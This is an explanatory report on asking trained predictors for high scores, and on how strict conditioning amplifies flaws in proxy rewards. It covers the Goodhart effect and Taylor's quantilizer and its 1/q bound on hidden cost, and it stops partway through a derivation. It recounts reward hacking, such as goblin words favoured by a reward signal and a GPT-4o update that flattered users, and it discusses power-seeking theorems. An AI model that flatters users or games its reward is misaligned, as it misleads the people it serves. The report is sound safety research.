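# Conditioning Strength and Optimization Pressure: Asking a Predictor for Moderate or Extreme Success

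## Predictors, conditions and imperfect measures of success

Success conditioning is a method for getting good behaviour from a model that has only learned to predict behaviour. The model trains on records of what people or machines did, and it can reproduce that mixture of good and bad. The user then asks only for behaviour that ends well. The output changes slightly if the user requests a slightly better result than usual, and a great deal if the user requests the best result on record, so the strictness of the request controls how hard the system selects. This matters for AI safety because the measure of "ends well" is nearly always flawed, and hard selection favours behaviour that scores well because of the flaws.

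### Predictors and the base distribution

A *predictor* is a model that has learned to reproduce the distribution of behaviour in its data. Language models are the familiar example. A language model takes in text split into short pieces (tokens) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The *base distribution* is the distribution of behaviour the model produces when nobody asks for success. If clumsy replies make up a third of the data, they should make up about a third of the samples.

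Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, puts this into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the base model's next-token probabilities are the behaviour policy, meaning the rule that generated the data. Success is a yes-or-no event at the end of a run, such as a correct answer or a favourable human rating. The success-conditioned policy π₊ gives each action the frequency it had, in that state, among the runs that succeeded:

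π₊(a | s) = P(action a | state s, the run succeeds)

where P refers to runs of the base policy. In Russo's plain wording the rule is to "act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". A developer can follow it by throwing away the failed runs and training a new model on the rest, which is now routine in the later training of language models. Or the developer can keep every run, label each with its result, and ask for a good label afterwards.

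### Asking for a return

A *return-conditioned model* takes the second route. It trains on behaviour labelled with the return, which is the total reward that a run collects. The historical example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which rewrote recordings of Atari play and of simulated robots as sequences of triples. Each triple holds the return-to-go (the reward still to come before the episode ends), the state and the action. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models, then learned to predict each action from the most recent stretch of the sequence. The training loss is ordinary prediction error, with no bonus for high scores. Bad runs are as useful for training as good ones, because the labels record how well each run went.

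When the model is used, there is no recorded future, so the operator sets the return-to-go by hand. If the operator enters 10 and the environment gives a reward of 3 for the network's first action, the program enters 7 beside the next state, and it keeps subtracting rewards until the episode ends. Chen and colleagues suggest the maximum possible return as the target for expert behaviour. In one of their examples, the training data consist entirely of random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 at every node except the goal. A model that only imitated those walks would wander, but the return-conditioned model takes the shortest path when given the highest available return at each node.

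Return labels help more on some tasks than on others. On the Atari game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, the network averaged 267.5 with return labels and 138.9 without them, though the three training runs behind each figure differed widely. On Qbert the labels did not help (15.1 with, 17.3 without). Still, when Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, the return the model achieved tracked the target on every task, almost exactly in Pong and in two of the simulated locomotion tasks. In Seaquest the model could follow targets above the best episode in its data.

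According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of these models generally set the starting target above the highest theoretically possible return. No recorded behaviour achieves this target, so the distribution of behaviour given that return is undefined, and the network's output is extrapolation.

A present-day descendant in robotics uses a more cautious setting. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A separate network estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went after it than the network had forecast. The robot model trains on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" attached to actions above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. In deployment it receives the positive label. The designers control how exclusive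 "positive" is by choosing the threshold. In pre-training about 30% of the demonstration data qualified, and in later rounds usually about 40% of the robot's own attempts did. For T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had yielded reliable but slow robots, they tightened the threshold so that about 10% qualified. The 96-robot study *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) included an advantage-conditioned baseline that gave the positive label to everything above the 70th percentile, or the top 30%.

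Amin and colleagues could also adjust a second setting, which exaggerates the difference between the conditioned and unconditioned models when the model is used. They found that high values can push the robot's actions to the edge of what it has learned and make its movements too aggressive. For this practical reason, rather than because of a theory of safety, they relied mainly on the threshold and kept the second setting moderate.

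### Ten actions and two conditions

A small example with invented figures shows how a condition changes a distribution. In this example, a predictor has learned from a help desk's archive. For one kind of complaint, the archive contains ten ways of responding, and the score is the customer's rating out of ten.

| Action | Score | Base probability | Given score at least 8 | Given score equals 10 |
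|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Send a stock reply | 3 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| B. Ask the customer to wait | 4 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| C. Link to the manual | 5 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| D. Explain a fix | 6 | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| E. Explain a fix and check back | 7 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| F. Repair the fault remotely | 8 | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| G. Send a replacement | 8 | 6% | 30% | 0 |
| H. Repair the fault and phone to confirm | 9 | 4% | 20% | 0 |
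| I. Repair the fault within the hour | 10 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| J. Promise a refund the firm will not pay | 10 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

With no condition, the predictor mostly sends stock replies and asks people to wait, because that is what the help desk mostly did. The condition "score at least 8" removes five actions. The five that remain together had 20% of the base probability, and this share is the kept fraction, q. Conditioning divides each remaining action's base probability by q so that the probabilities add up to 100% again. This keeps their proportions the same, so F is still twice as likely as H, as it was in the archive.

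The condition "score equals 10" keeps only I and J, for which q is 2%. The predictor now makes the false promise one time in four, although the help desk did so once in two hundred cases. Conditioning multiplies the shares of the false promise and the repair within the hour by the same factor, exactly 1/q, or 50, because both score 10.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hidden cost

The customer's rating is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure. The firm's owners want the *true reward*, a fault that stays fixed and a customer who still trusts the firm next month. The *hidden cost* of an action is its proxy reward minus its true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines its "proxy gap" the other way round, as true minus proxy, so a positive hidden cost is a negative proxy gap.

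Suppose that only J's rating, out of the ten, is wrong. The customer is delighted on the day and gives a 10, but the broken promise does damage that puts the true reward at −20, so the rating is 30 too high. The averages over the predictor's behaviour are then as follows.

| Condition | Kept fraction q | Mean proxy reward | Mean hidden cost | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.48 | 0.15 | 5.33 |
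| Score at least 7 | 32% | 7.88 | 0.47 | 7.41 |
| Score at least 8 | 20% | 8.40 | 0.75 | 7.65 |
| Score at least 9 | 6% | 9.33 | 2.50 | 6.83 |
| Score equals 10 | 2% | 10.00 | 7.50 | 2.50 |

The proxy improves with each row of the table. The true reward improves at first, peaks at "at least 8", and ends lower than it was with no condition. This is the *Goodhart effect*, the loss of agreement between proxy and true reward once somebody selects for the proxy. It is named after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates four forms of the effect, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The table also shows that the effect can occur even with an accurate proxy, since the rating is wrong only once in two hundred cases across the whole archive.

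Real proxies can reward features that their designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its chat models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing the creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the personality, and OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. The selection came from reinforcement learning rather than conditioning, but the fault lay in the score, so a predictor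 conditioned on high values of the same score would have favoured the same words.

The goblins did little harm, but a year earlier an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names as one likely contributor a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update because its offline evaluations and trials with small groups of users had generally looked good. The measurements that might have revealed the problem failed to capture it, just as the reward signal had.

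### Mild optimization

Someone who distrusts the score can use *mild optimization*, which means seeking good results while deliberately stopping short of the best-scoring option. Setting a modest goal is not the same thing. An agent that must secure a rating of at least 8 by any means could still choose the false refund every time, since nothing gets a high rating more dependably. A predictor conditioned on the same threshold is milder because it chooses among the acceptable actions with the same relative frequencies as the help desk, which rarely lied. The quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour, formalizes this idea. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the most extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones.

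The case for mildness assumes that exploiting a flawed score takes more searching than doing the job properly. Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), accepts this intuition but does not expect the safety gained by limiting optimization to be worth the lost performance, because the limit restricts the agent's planning and execution everywhere, including the many places where the score is sound. Robot results from Amin and colleagues count somewhat against this. With 10% to 40% of the data marked as positive, and with human corrections and fresh practice data on some tasks, the robots more than doubled their output on the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. Moderate selection can evidently improve performance, but these results don't settle whether it improves safety, because people judged the robots on whether the shirt was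 folded, and a score that close to the true reward leaves little hidden harm to avoid.

The right setting is hard to choose beforehand. In the help-desk example, "at least 8" is the best whole-number threshold, but this depends on J's hidden cost, which is 30. If the hidden cost were below 4, the firm should ask for a 10. The best request would be "at least 9" if the cost were between 4 and 16, and "at least 7" if it were above about 56. The designer knows the scores and base probabilities but not the hidden cost, and the strictest request always looks best on scores alone.

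Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build a general argument on this blindness. They represent growing optimization pressure much as the table does, by conditioning on a shrinking top fraction of proxy scores. Whether the true reward then keeps rising, levels off or collapses depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Nobody can inspect that distribution without a mathematical statement of the true goal, and designers who had one would not need the proxy. They conclude that the breaking point cannot be located in advance and that the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit.

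The argument gives strong reason to doubt that anyone can compute the best setting, but a designer might still be able to justify one that is good enough. That would require a guarantee that holds wherever the proxy's errors lie and rests on things the designer can know, such as the kept fraction and a limit on how much harm ordinary behaviour does. So there are two questions about how strongly to condition: whether some target makes a predictor useful while keeping the hidden harm tolerable, and whether anyone can justify that target before seeing the results.

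## Quantilization: choosing at random from the best fraction

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that, under certain conditions, gives the guarantee a cautious designer needs. Taylor then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, chooses from a trusted distribution of actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that with this weighting, the agent behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. In this report's terms, the trusted distribution is the base distribution, and expected utility, the score Taylor uses to rank the actions, is the proxy reward.

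### The exact rule, including ties

Sometimes no score cutoff selects exactly the best 10% of actions. In the help-desk example, the actions that score 9 or 10 make up 6% of ordinary behaviour, and adding those that score 8 brings the total to 20%. The definition therefore has to include only part of the group that scores 8.

Write b(a) for the base probability of action a and U(a) for its proxy reward. The threshold M is the lowest score for which the actions scoring strictly above it hold no more than q of the base probability. (When q is 1, M is just the lowest score in the set.) Let "above" be the total base probability of the actions that score more than M, and "tied" the total for those that score exactly M. The q-quantilizer then chooses each action with this probability:

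Q(a) = b(a)/q, if U(a) is greater than M

Q(a) = b(a)/q × (q − above)/tied, if U(a) equals M

Q(a) = 0, if U(a) is less than M

For q = 10% at the help desk, M is 8. The agent chooses an action that scores above M 60% of the time, and otherwise chooses between the two that score 8 in their usual proportion.

| Action | Score | Base probability | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F. Repair the fault remotely | 8 | 8% | 22.9% | 0 |
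| G. Send a replacement | 8 | 6% | 17.1% | 0 |
| H. Repair the fault and phone to confirm | 9 | 4% | 40% | 0 |
| I. Repair the fault within the hour | 10 | 1.5% | 15% | 75% |
| J. Promise a refund the firm will not pay | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, have tied actions share in proportion. Taylor, and later Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, put tied actions in an arbitrary order instead. The choice matters a good deal at q = 1%. If the order puts I first, I fills the whole 1% and the agent never makes the false promise, but if J comes first, the agent makes it half the time.

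At q = 1, the quantilizer matches the base distribution. At every q, it chooses only actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it converges on the best-scoring of these.

### Why hidden cost grows at most 1/q times

The guarantee takes three steps. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Actions above the threshold gain exactly that factor, and actions below it drop to zero. At the threshold, the factor (q − above)/tied cannot exceed 1, because otherwise the actions scoring M or more would hold less than q of the base probability, and a lower score would have qualified as the threshold. So, for every action:

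Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q

Now suppose that the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, which means that the proxy may flatter an action but never undersells it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) then preserves the inequality. Adding up over all the actions gives:

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost of the base distribution

If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q.

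A 0.1-quantilizer therefore costs at most 10 times as much in hidden harm as ordinary behaviour does, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The help desk's average hidden cost was 0.15. At q = 0.1 the ceiling is 1.5, and the quantilizer reaches it exactly, since it makes the false promise 5% of the time at a cost of 30. At q = 0.01 the ceiling is 15 and the actual cost is 7.5, because the tie with the honest quick repair halves the damage. (With J ranked first, the cost would be the full 15.)

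The same arithmetic bounds the probability of a disaster, counting a disaster as a cost of 1 and everything else as 0. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in a million decisions, the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 and the 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 10,000. But if ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in a hundred decisions, the bound at q = 0.01 is a probability of 1, which guarantees nothing.

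The proof doesn't depend on the proxy's accuracy, so the ceiling would hold even if somebody had designed the score to reward the worst actions. A designer who cannot locate the proxy's errors needs this kind of guarantee, which is much stronger than a run of good test results. However, it depends entirely on k and on the assumption that hidden cost is never negative.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

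Taylor gave a reason to choose quantilization over other rules that are milder than maximization. He or she proved that if a designer knows only that hidden cost is non-negative and averages at most k under the base distribution, no other strategy achieves the same average proxy reward as quantilization with a lower worst-case cost.

To see why, suppose an opponent can place the hidden cost on any actions, as long as the base average stays at k. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action whose base probability the strategy multiplies by the largest factor, r, which makes the expected cost r × k. To keep the expected cost at or below k/q, a designer must therefore keep every action's probability at or below b(a)/q. The quantilizer collects the most proxy reward under these ceilings by filling the best-scoring action up to its ceiling, then the next best, and so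 on until the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose that the help desk's agent instead imitates the archive nine times in ten, and otherwise always makes the quick repair, which scores 10. The probability of the quick repair rises from 1.5% to about 11.4%, a factor of about 7.6, and the agent's average score is only 5.9. A quantilizer that allows the same factor averages 8.6. The first agent concentrates its whole departure from ordinary behaviour on one action, which is the one the opponent would target.

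An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to the demonstrators has a worse version of this problem, since it tends to choose a single action. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) extends the point to schemes that alternate between imitating and optimizing. When actions form a continuum, any single one has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

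The theorem ranks strategies by their guarantees, not their actual results. In the help-desk example, the best strategy is to make the quick repair every time, since it is honest and scores 10. The theorem ranks the 2% quantilizer higher, even though it lies a quarter of the time, because it assumes the designer doesn't know which of the two top-scoring actions is the bad one. A designer who does know should use that knowledge. The imaginary opponent is still a realistic concern, because hidden cost reaches the ceiling whenever all of it falls on actions that score above the threshold, and we would expect to find tricks that exploit the score among those actions.

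The bound also gives a way to choose q. The guaranteed true reward is the average proxy reward minus k/q, which the designer can calculate for every q from the scores and base probabilities. The designer starts with a tiny fraction and widens it as long as the next action's score is higher than the current guaranteed average. With k = 0.15, the guaranteed average at q = 20% is 7.65 and the next action scores only 7, so the designer should stop there. The same q was best when the false promise was known to be at fault, but this method finds it without the designer knowing which action is at fault. If k were 1, the best fraction would be 46%. If k were above about 2.5, imitation would have the best guarantee.

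So the answer to whether anyone can justify a setting in advance is a conditional yes. It depends on a believable figure for k.

### When the proxy can undersell an action

The assumption that hidden cost is never negative is questionable, because ratings miss good things as well as bad ones. Carey's "robust reward problem" is a framework for studying what happens when they do.

The setup consists of the available actions, an explicit reward U (the proxy), a set of possible implicit rewards I, and a distribution of human demonstrations. The true reward is U + I, so the implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it properly in the demonstrations. The designer looks for the strategy with the best worst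 case over all implicit rewards for which the demonstrations are k-adequate. Carey found that the best strategy depends on how high and how low the implicit reward can go.

| Possible implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilization | Quantilizer's mean proxy reward − k/q − c(1−q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximization or imitation | The larger of: highest proxy reward − c; mean base proxy reward − k |
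| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Mean base proxy reward − k |

**Limited above.** Taylor's original setting is c = 0. One of Carey's test tasks, a pinball video game, fits this setting. The explicit reward is the game score, and the implicit reward is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The penalty can only subtract, so the total reward for a way of playing is never higher than its score.

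For a positive c, we can treat c − I as the cost. It is never negative, and its base average is at most c + k, so the 1/q bound applies. But the guarantee weakens quickly as c grows. Suppose a customer's rating can be up to one point too low. The guarantee for the 20% quantilizer then drops from 7.65 to 3.65, which is worse than the 5.33 that plain imitation guarantees. The best fraction becomes 62%, with a guarantee of about 5.85, so most of the guaranteed advantage over imitation is lost.

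Now suppose that unnoticed effects are limited only from below, because an insurer caps the harm from any one reply at 3 points but a reply may do any amount of unnoticed good. The demonstrations' good average is no longer informative, because stock replies might hide an enormous benefit that balances a 3-point harm in every other reply. An agent that stops sending stock replies would then keep the harm and lose the benefit. The 20% quantilizer can guarantee only 8.40 − 3 = 5.40, while always choosing the reply with the best score guarantees 10 − 3 = 7. With a cap of 20 points, choosing the best score guarantees only 10 − 20 = −10, and imitation's 5.33 is the best guarantee available. Imitation becomes the better choice when the cap exceeds about 4.7 points.

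Carey's statement of this result is slightly too strong. It puts every strategy's worst case below both of these bounds, but each bound is the worst-case guarantee of some strategy. The proof shows that any strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two bounds, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitation keeps its guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The overused action could hide a huge harm and the neglected one a huge benefit, in amounts that cancel out under the demonstrations. At the help desk, for example, remote repairs might leave a security hole in customers' machines while stock replies win lasting loyalty. The demonstrators break even, and so does imitation, because it keeps both actions in the same proportions. The 20% quantilizer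 makes remote repairs 40% of the time and never sends a stock reply, so its loss has no limit.

Taylor had already seen a form of this problem. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. If half of all everyday actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, their average effect is zero, but the harms alone average 50 across all actions. The 1/q rule allows a quantilizer to multiply that average harm by up to 1/q, and it doesn't guarantee any of the benefits.

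*When to use quantilization* treats the unlimited case as the right one for a fully general autonomous agent, since its actions can have very far-reaching consequences, good or bad. For narrower tasks, Carey leaves open which case applies and lists what would have to hold for quantilization to be useful. Being somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough for the job. The humans must have put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations. The agent must not make enormous, unnoticed benefits less frequent. Finally, some fairly common actions must be much better than average, because otherwise imitation does as well.

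These conditions seem easiest to meet when the task is small and offers few ways to do unexpected good. Folding a shirt probably meets them, but running a company does not. Carey's experiments with quantilizers in three simulated tasks gave mixed results.

### What the base distribution has to supply

As MIRI's examples show, a quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution rather than from the proxy. An agent trying to lower cancer rates might raise the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A flawed proxy could score this plan highly, but a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it because the plan has low probability under the base distribution.

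An old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do their work, since maximizing is a reliable way to clear a threshold. The same reasoning limits this risk for a quantilizer. If human workers hand their job to an unrestrained maximizer once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100, though that limit may still be too high.

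The choice of base distribution is therefore critical, as Taylor acknowledged. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn writes that a natural way to get one is to train a generative model on human behaviour and then condition it. Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much to such a model. Whatever makes the output more powerful also makes it less likely under the base distribution, which loosens the guarantee by the same factor. Keeping the best 1% is less than 7 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 100) and takes about 100 samples for each answer, so a bigger model may be a better use of computing power.

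A commenter on the post replied that Jermyn had picked the wrong comparison, because quantilization aims to be safer than a system that optimizes freely, in cases where the training distribution really is safe and a little filtering is enough. This seems right about what the theorem offers, though it implies that the benefit is modest. Two separate questions are whether a trained predictor remains trustworthy when an operator asks it for rare behaviour, and what happens when the agent makes many decisions in a row. On the second, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

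Another commenter on the post observed that the guarantee relies on an upper limit to the hidden harm of each action. Strictly, the theorem needs a limit only on the average, but samples are a poor way to estimate the average when the harm from a single action has no limit. If one action in a million does a billion units of hidden harm, it adds 1,000 to the average, yet somebody who inspects 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of never seeing it. So although the designer sets the kept fraction, the figure for k is always partly an assumption about harms that nobody has observed.

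### Quantilizers and power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli's result about a tendency to seek power is narrower than its title suggests, though it does cover quantilizers and can sound like an argument against using them.

Turner and Tadepalli ask what an agent would do under many different goals, which they generate by rearranging a utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way. Their Pac-Man example has three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. Three utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives under four of them, because survival leaves two outcomes open and death leaves only one. In general, if one set of options contains n copies of another (in a precise sense that involves relabelling outcomes), then the rearranged goals that favour the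 larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli count an action as seeking power when it keeps more options open in this way.

They proved the same ratio for minimizers, for agents that choose at random among options above a threshold, and for agents that draw a few options and keep the best. For quantilizers, they proved it for every q with a *uniform base distribution*, in which every available option is equally likely. With q = 1/2 in the Pac-Man case, the top-ranked outcome gets two thirds of the probability and the next gets one third, so the agent is more likely to survive under four arrangements and more likely to die under two.

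The proof works because a uniform base treats all outcomes alike, so only their utilities matter. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour doesn't, so the conclusion can fail. If the base distribution in the Pac-Man case put 99% on the ghost and 0.5% on each fruit, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose the ghost at least 90% of the time under all six arrangements. In the theorem, the ghost stands for any outcome that leaves the agent without power. Similarly, if seizing power is rare under the base distribution, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do it, whatever its goal.

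So the result counts against a quantilizer that samples evenly from all possible plans, but it does not show that quantilizing human behaviour leads to power-seeking. A base distribution that is safe only because it mostly does nothing offers limited reassurance, because operators who get nothing useful will run the agent again until something interesting comes out, and safety will then depend on the interesting plans.

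Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world. Their count also weights every rearrangement of a goal equally, which is not how designers choose goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues more broadly that such theorems do not establish the convergence on power that arguments about existential risk require.

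### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed a "targeted impact" variant of the quantilizer. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires the agent to have low impact only in a specified domain, rather than everywhere. The hope is to gain much of the benefit of maximization without a proportional loss of safety.

The help-desk figures show how such a restriction might help. Suppose the firm is sure that hidden harm depends only on what a reply commits the firm to: a repair, a replacement, a refund, or nothing. It then needs to apply the 1/q ceiling only to these four kinds of commitment. At q = 20%, the agent may commit to a repair up to 67.5% of the time, a replacement up to 30%, and a refund up to 2.5%. Among repairs it can maximize freely, so it always chooses the quick one, which scores 10. The average score rises from 8.40 to 9.40, while the ceiling on hidden cost stays at 0.75.

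Jermyn could not see how Taylor's proposal improves on ordinary quantilizers. The condition at the end of Taylor's discussion looked identical to the one for ordinary quantilizers, so it seemed to lead to the same algorithm and the same trade-off between power and safety. Jermyn said this might be a misunderstanding and asked for corrections.

In the help-desk version, at least, the gain comes from the firm's extra knowledge that one repair is as harmless as another. If this is false, the agent has made the quick repair 45 times more likely than it was, and the upper bound on hidden cost rises from 0.75 to 6.75. Designers should use knowledge of where harm cannot come from if they have it. Otherwise, they are left with the ordinary quantilizer and its factor of 1/q.

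## When asking a predictor for success amounts to quantilization

A predictor trained on behaviour labelled with its score can do what Taylor's agent does. The training data give the base distribution, the labels rank the actions, and asking for a high label makes the predictor sample from the high-ranked ones. Under certain assumptions, the samples follow exactly the distribution that Taylor defined, so the 1/q limit on hidden cost also applies.

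### From Bayes' rule to the quantilizer

Write E for the condition, for example "the score is at least 8". Bayes' rule turns the chance of a result given an action into the chance of an action given the result. It gives the predictor's behaviour when a user asks for E:

P(a | E) = b(a) × P(E | a) / P(E)

Suppose that every action has one fixed score. Then P(E | a) is 1 for an action that meets the condition and 0 for any other. P(E) is the total base probability of the actions that meet it, which is the kept fraction q. So the formula becomes:

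P(a | E) = b(a)/q, if U(a) is at least the threshold

P(a | E) = 0, otherwise

This is the quantilizer's rule without its special handling of ties. If the user sets the threshold at the score that only the best tenth of ordinary behaviour reaches, the predictor becomes a 0.1-quantilizer.

Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the AI Safety Camp research programme, derives the same identity for whole runs of behaviour, with "the return is at least β" as the condition. (Kolb labels each quantilizer by the share of behaviour below the threshold, so the kept fraction is one minus that share.) Kolb calls conditioning this way a slightly restrictive version of quantilization. It is restrictive because a condition on the score must treat tied actions alike, so at the help desk no threshold keeps exactly 10%. A user can still get the 10% quantilizer by asking for "at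 least 9" six times in ten and "exactly 8" the other four.

An older way to reach the same distribution is to draw actions from the unconditioned predictor and score each one until one clears the threshold. This takes 1/q draws on average, so ten for the best tenth. A conditioned predictor needs only one draw, because it learned during training which behaviour goes with which score. However, the user who filters checks the actual score of every action they accept, whereas the conditioned predictor's output depends on what its network has learned about the labels.

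### What the identity assumes

The identity describes an exact predictor, but a trained network only approximates one, and sometimes it barely responds to the request. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) trained a policy in the plain way on actions labelled with their advantage, then asked it for actions at the 10th and the 90th percentile. The policy often produced actions of the same quality for both requests, especially on long, hard tasks. Such a model behaves as if q were close to 1, whatever the user enters. Chen and colleagues' network tracked its targets far better, so this weakness depends on the model and the task. Responding too weakly makes the model less useful but not more dangerous. The guarantee fails when the network errs the other way and produces behaviour much rarer in the real base distribution than the formula allows.

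The identity also assumes that the action determines the score. When luck plays a part, P(E | a) can fall between 0 and 1, and conditioning scales each action's probability in proportion to its chance of success. Each action still becomes at most 1/q times as likely, because no chance of success exceeds 1, but the predictor is no longer sampling from the best fraction of actions.

Finally, the threshold must be a percentile of base behaviour in the situation at hand, because a fixed score does not guarantee any particular q. For example, 60% of replies to a billing query might earn a rating of 8, but only one in a thousand replies about a lost parcel. Asking for an 8 would then multiply hidden harm by at most 1.7 for the billing query and by up to 1,000 for the lost parcel.

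Current robot systems satisfy this assumption only roughly. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a robot model for handling objects on a desktop, sets its threshold at the 70th percentile of advantages over the pooled dataset. The baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* does the same, though it trains a separate value network for each task and always labels human corrections as positive. About 30% of the data therefore qualifies overall, but the share in any one situation can be very different. Where every action works about equally well, few will beat the forecast by enough to qualify. If only 1% do, the upper bound on hidden harm rises to 100 times the ordinary level, even though selection gains almost nothing there.

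A quantilizer is easy to build from data labelled with rewards, because one can condition on a reward in the top 5%, as Sam Marks pointed out in a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Internet text has such labels only implicitly, as when a passage is presented as prize-winning research, so a user of an ordinary language model has to express the condition as a prompt. *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a brief note from 2021, treats the prompted model as a quantilizer whose q equals the chance that a human would have written that prompt. If the prompt has 20 words and each had a 1% chance of coming next, q is 10⁻⁴⁰. The guarantee then limits harm only to 10⁴⁰ times the ordinary level, which is too high to be useful.

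A designer can avoid Carey's conclusion by treating the prompted model as the base distribution. The designer then needs evidence that the model behaves safely with that prompt, because the general safety of human writing no longer shows that the base distribution is safe. This difference in data may explain why an author at the research group Forethought told a reader that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem, while Marks thought the labelled case was trivial.

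### Fixed targets, percentiles and exponential favouring

Marks's 2022 essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* starts by contrasting two ways to make a picture of a cat. A program that adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, whereas a generative model that draws an image people would caption "cat" produces something that looks like a cat. Marks wants agents that work in the second way, and describes three methods of asking such an agent for high reward.

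The simplest approach is to choose a reward the user would be happy with, such as 100, and condition on it. Marks compares this to a satisficer, an agent that settles for "good enough". Both have a modest goal, but they pursue it differently. One reader objected that an agent aiming at a set score might seize control of its surroundings to make the score certain. Marks replied that the model tries to imitate past episodes with that score, rather than to make the score likely. The 1/q limit supports this reply, because it applies even to a trick that guarantees the target.

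Another option is to set the target at a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th. Marks prefers this option and calls it an implementation of a quantilizer. The essay is a little loose in describing it as conditioning on the 95th-percentile reward itself. Only the version in Marks's replies, which asks for any reward in the top 5%, is a quantilizer. Marks would also compute the percentile from stored episodes instead of asking the model to estimate it. One extreme score among 10,000 episodes barely moves the 95th percentile. The choice between a fixed target and a percentile matters more once the model retrains on its own output, because the percentile then rises with the model's performance.

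The most aggressive method is to favour every action according to its score, the higher the better. This is exponential reweighting:

Q*(a) = b(a) × e^(βU(a)) / Z

Here β sets the strength, and Z is the average of e^(βU) over base behaviour, which makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A return-conditioned model can do this by first drawing a target score, with each score's probability weighted by the exponential factor, and then drawing behaviour given that target. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses this procedure at every time step of a game. The network predicts which returns are likely from the current position, the program shifts that prediction towards high returns and draws a target from it, and the network chooses an action given the target. The user no longer has to enter a target return, and the targets stay high but plausible.

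Exponential reweighting is also what a common form of reinforcement learning aims at. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and measure the drift by KL divergence. Marks's appendix, which came out of a discussion with Ben Edelman, shows that the ideal result of such training is Q*. For any distribution Q, the following equation holds:

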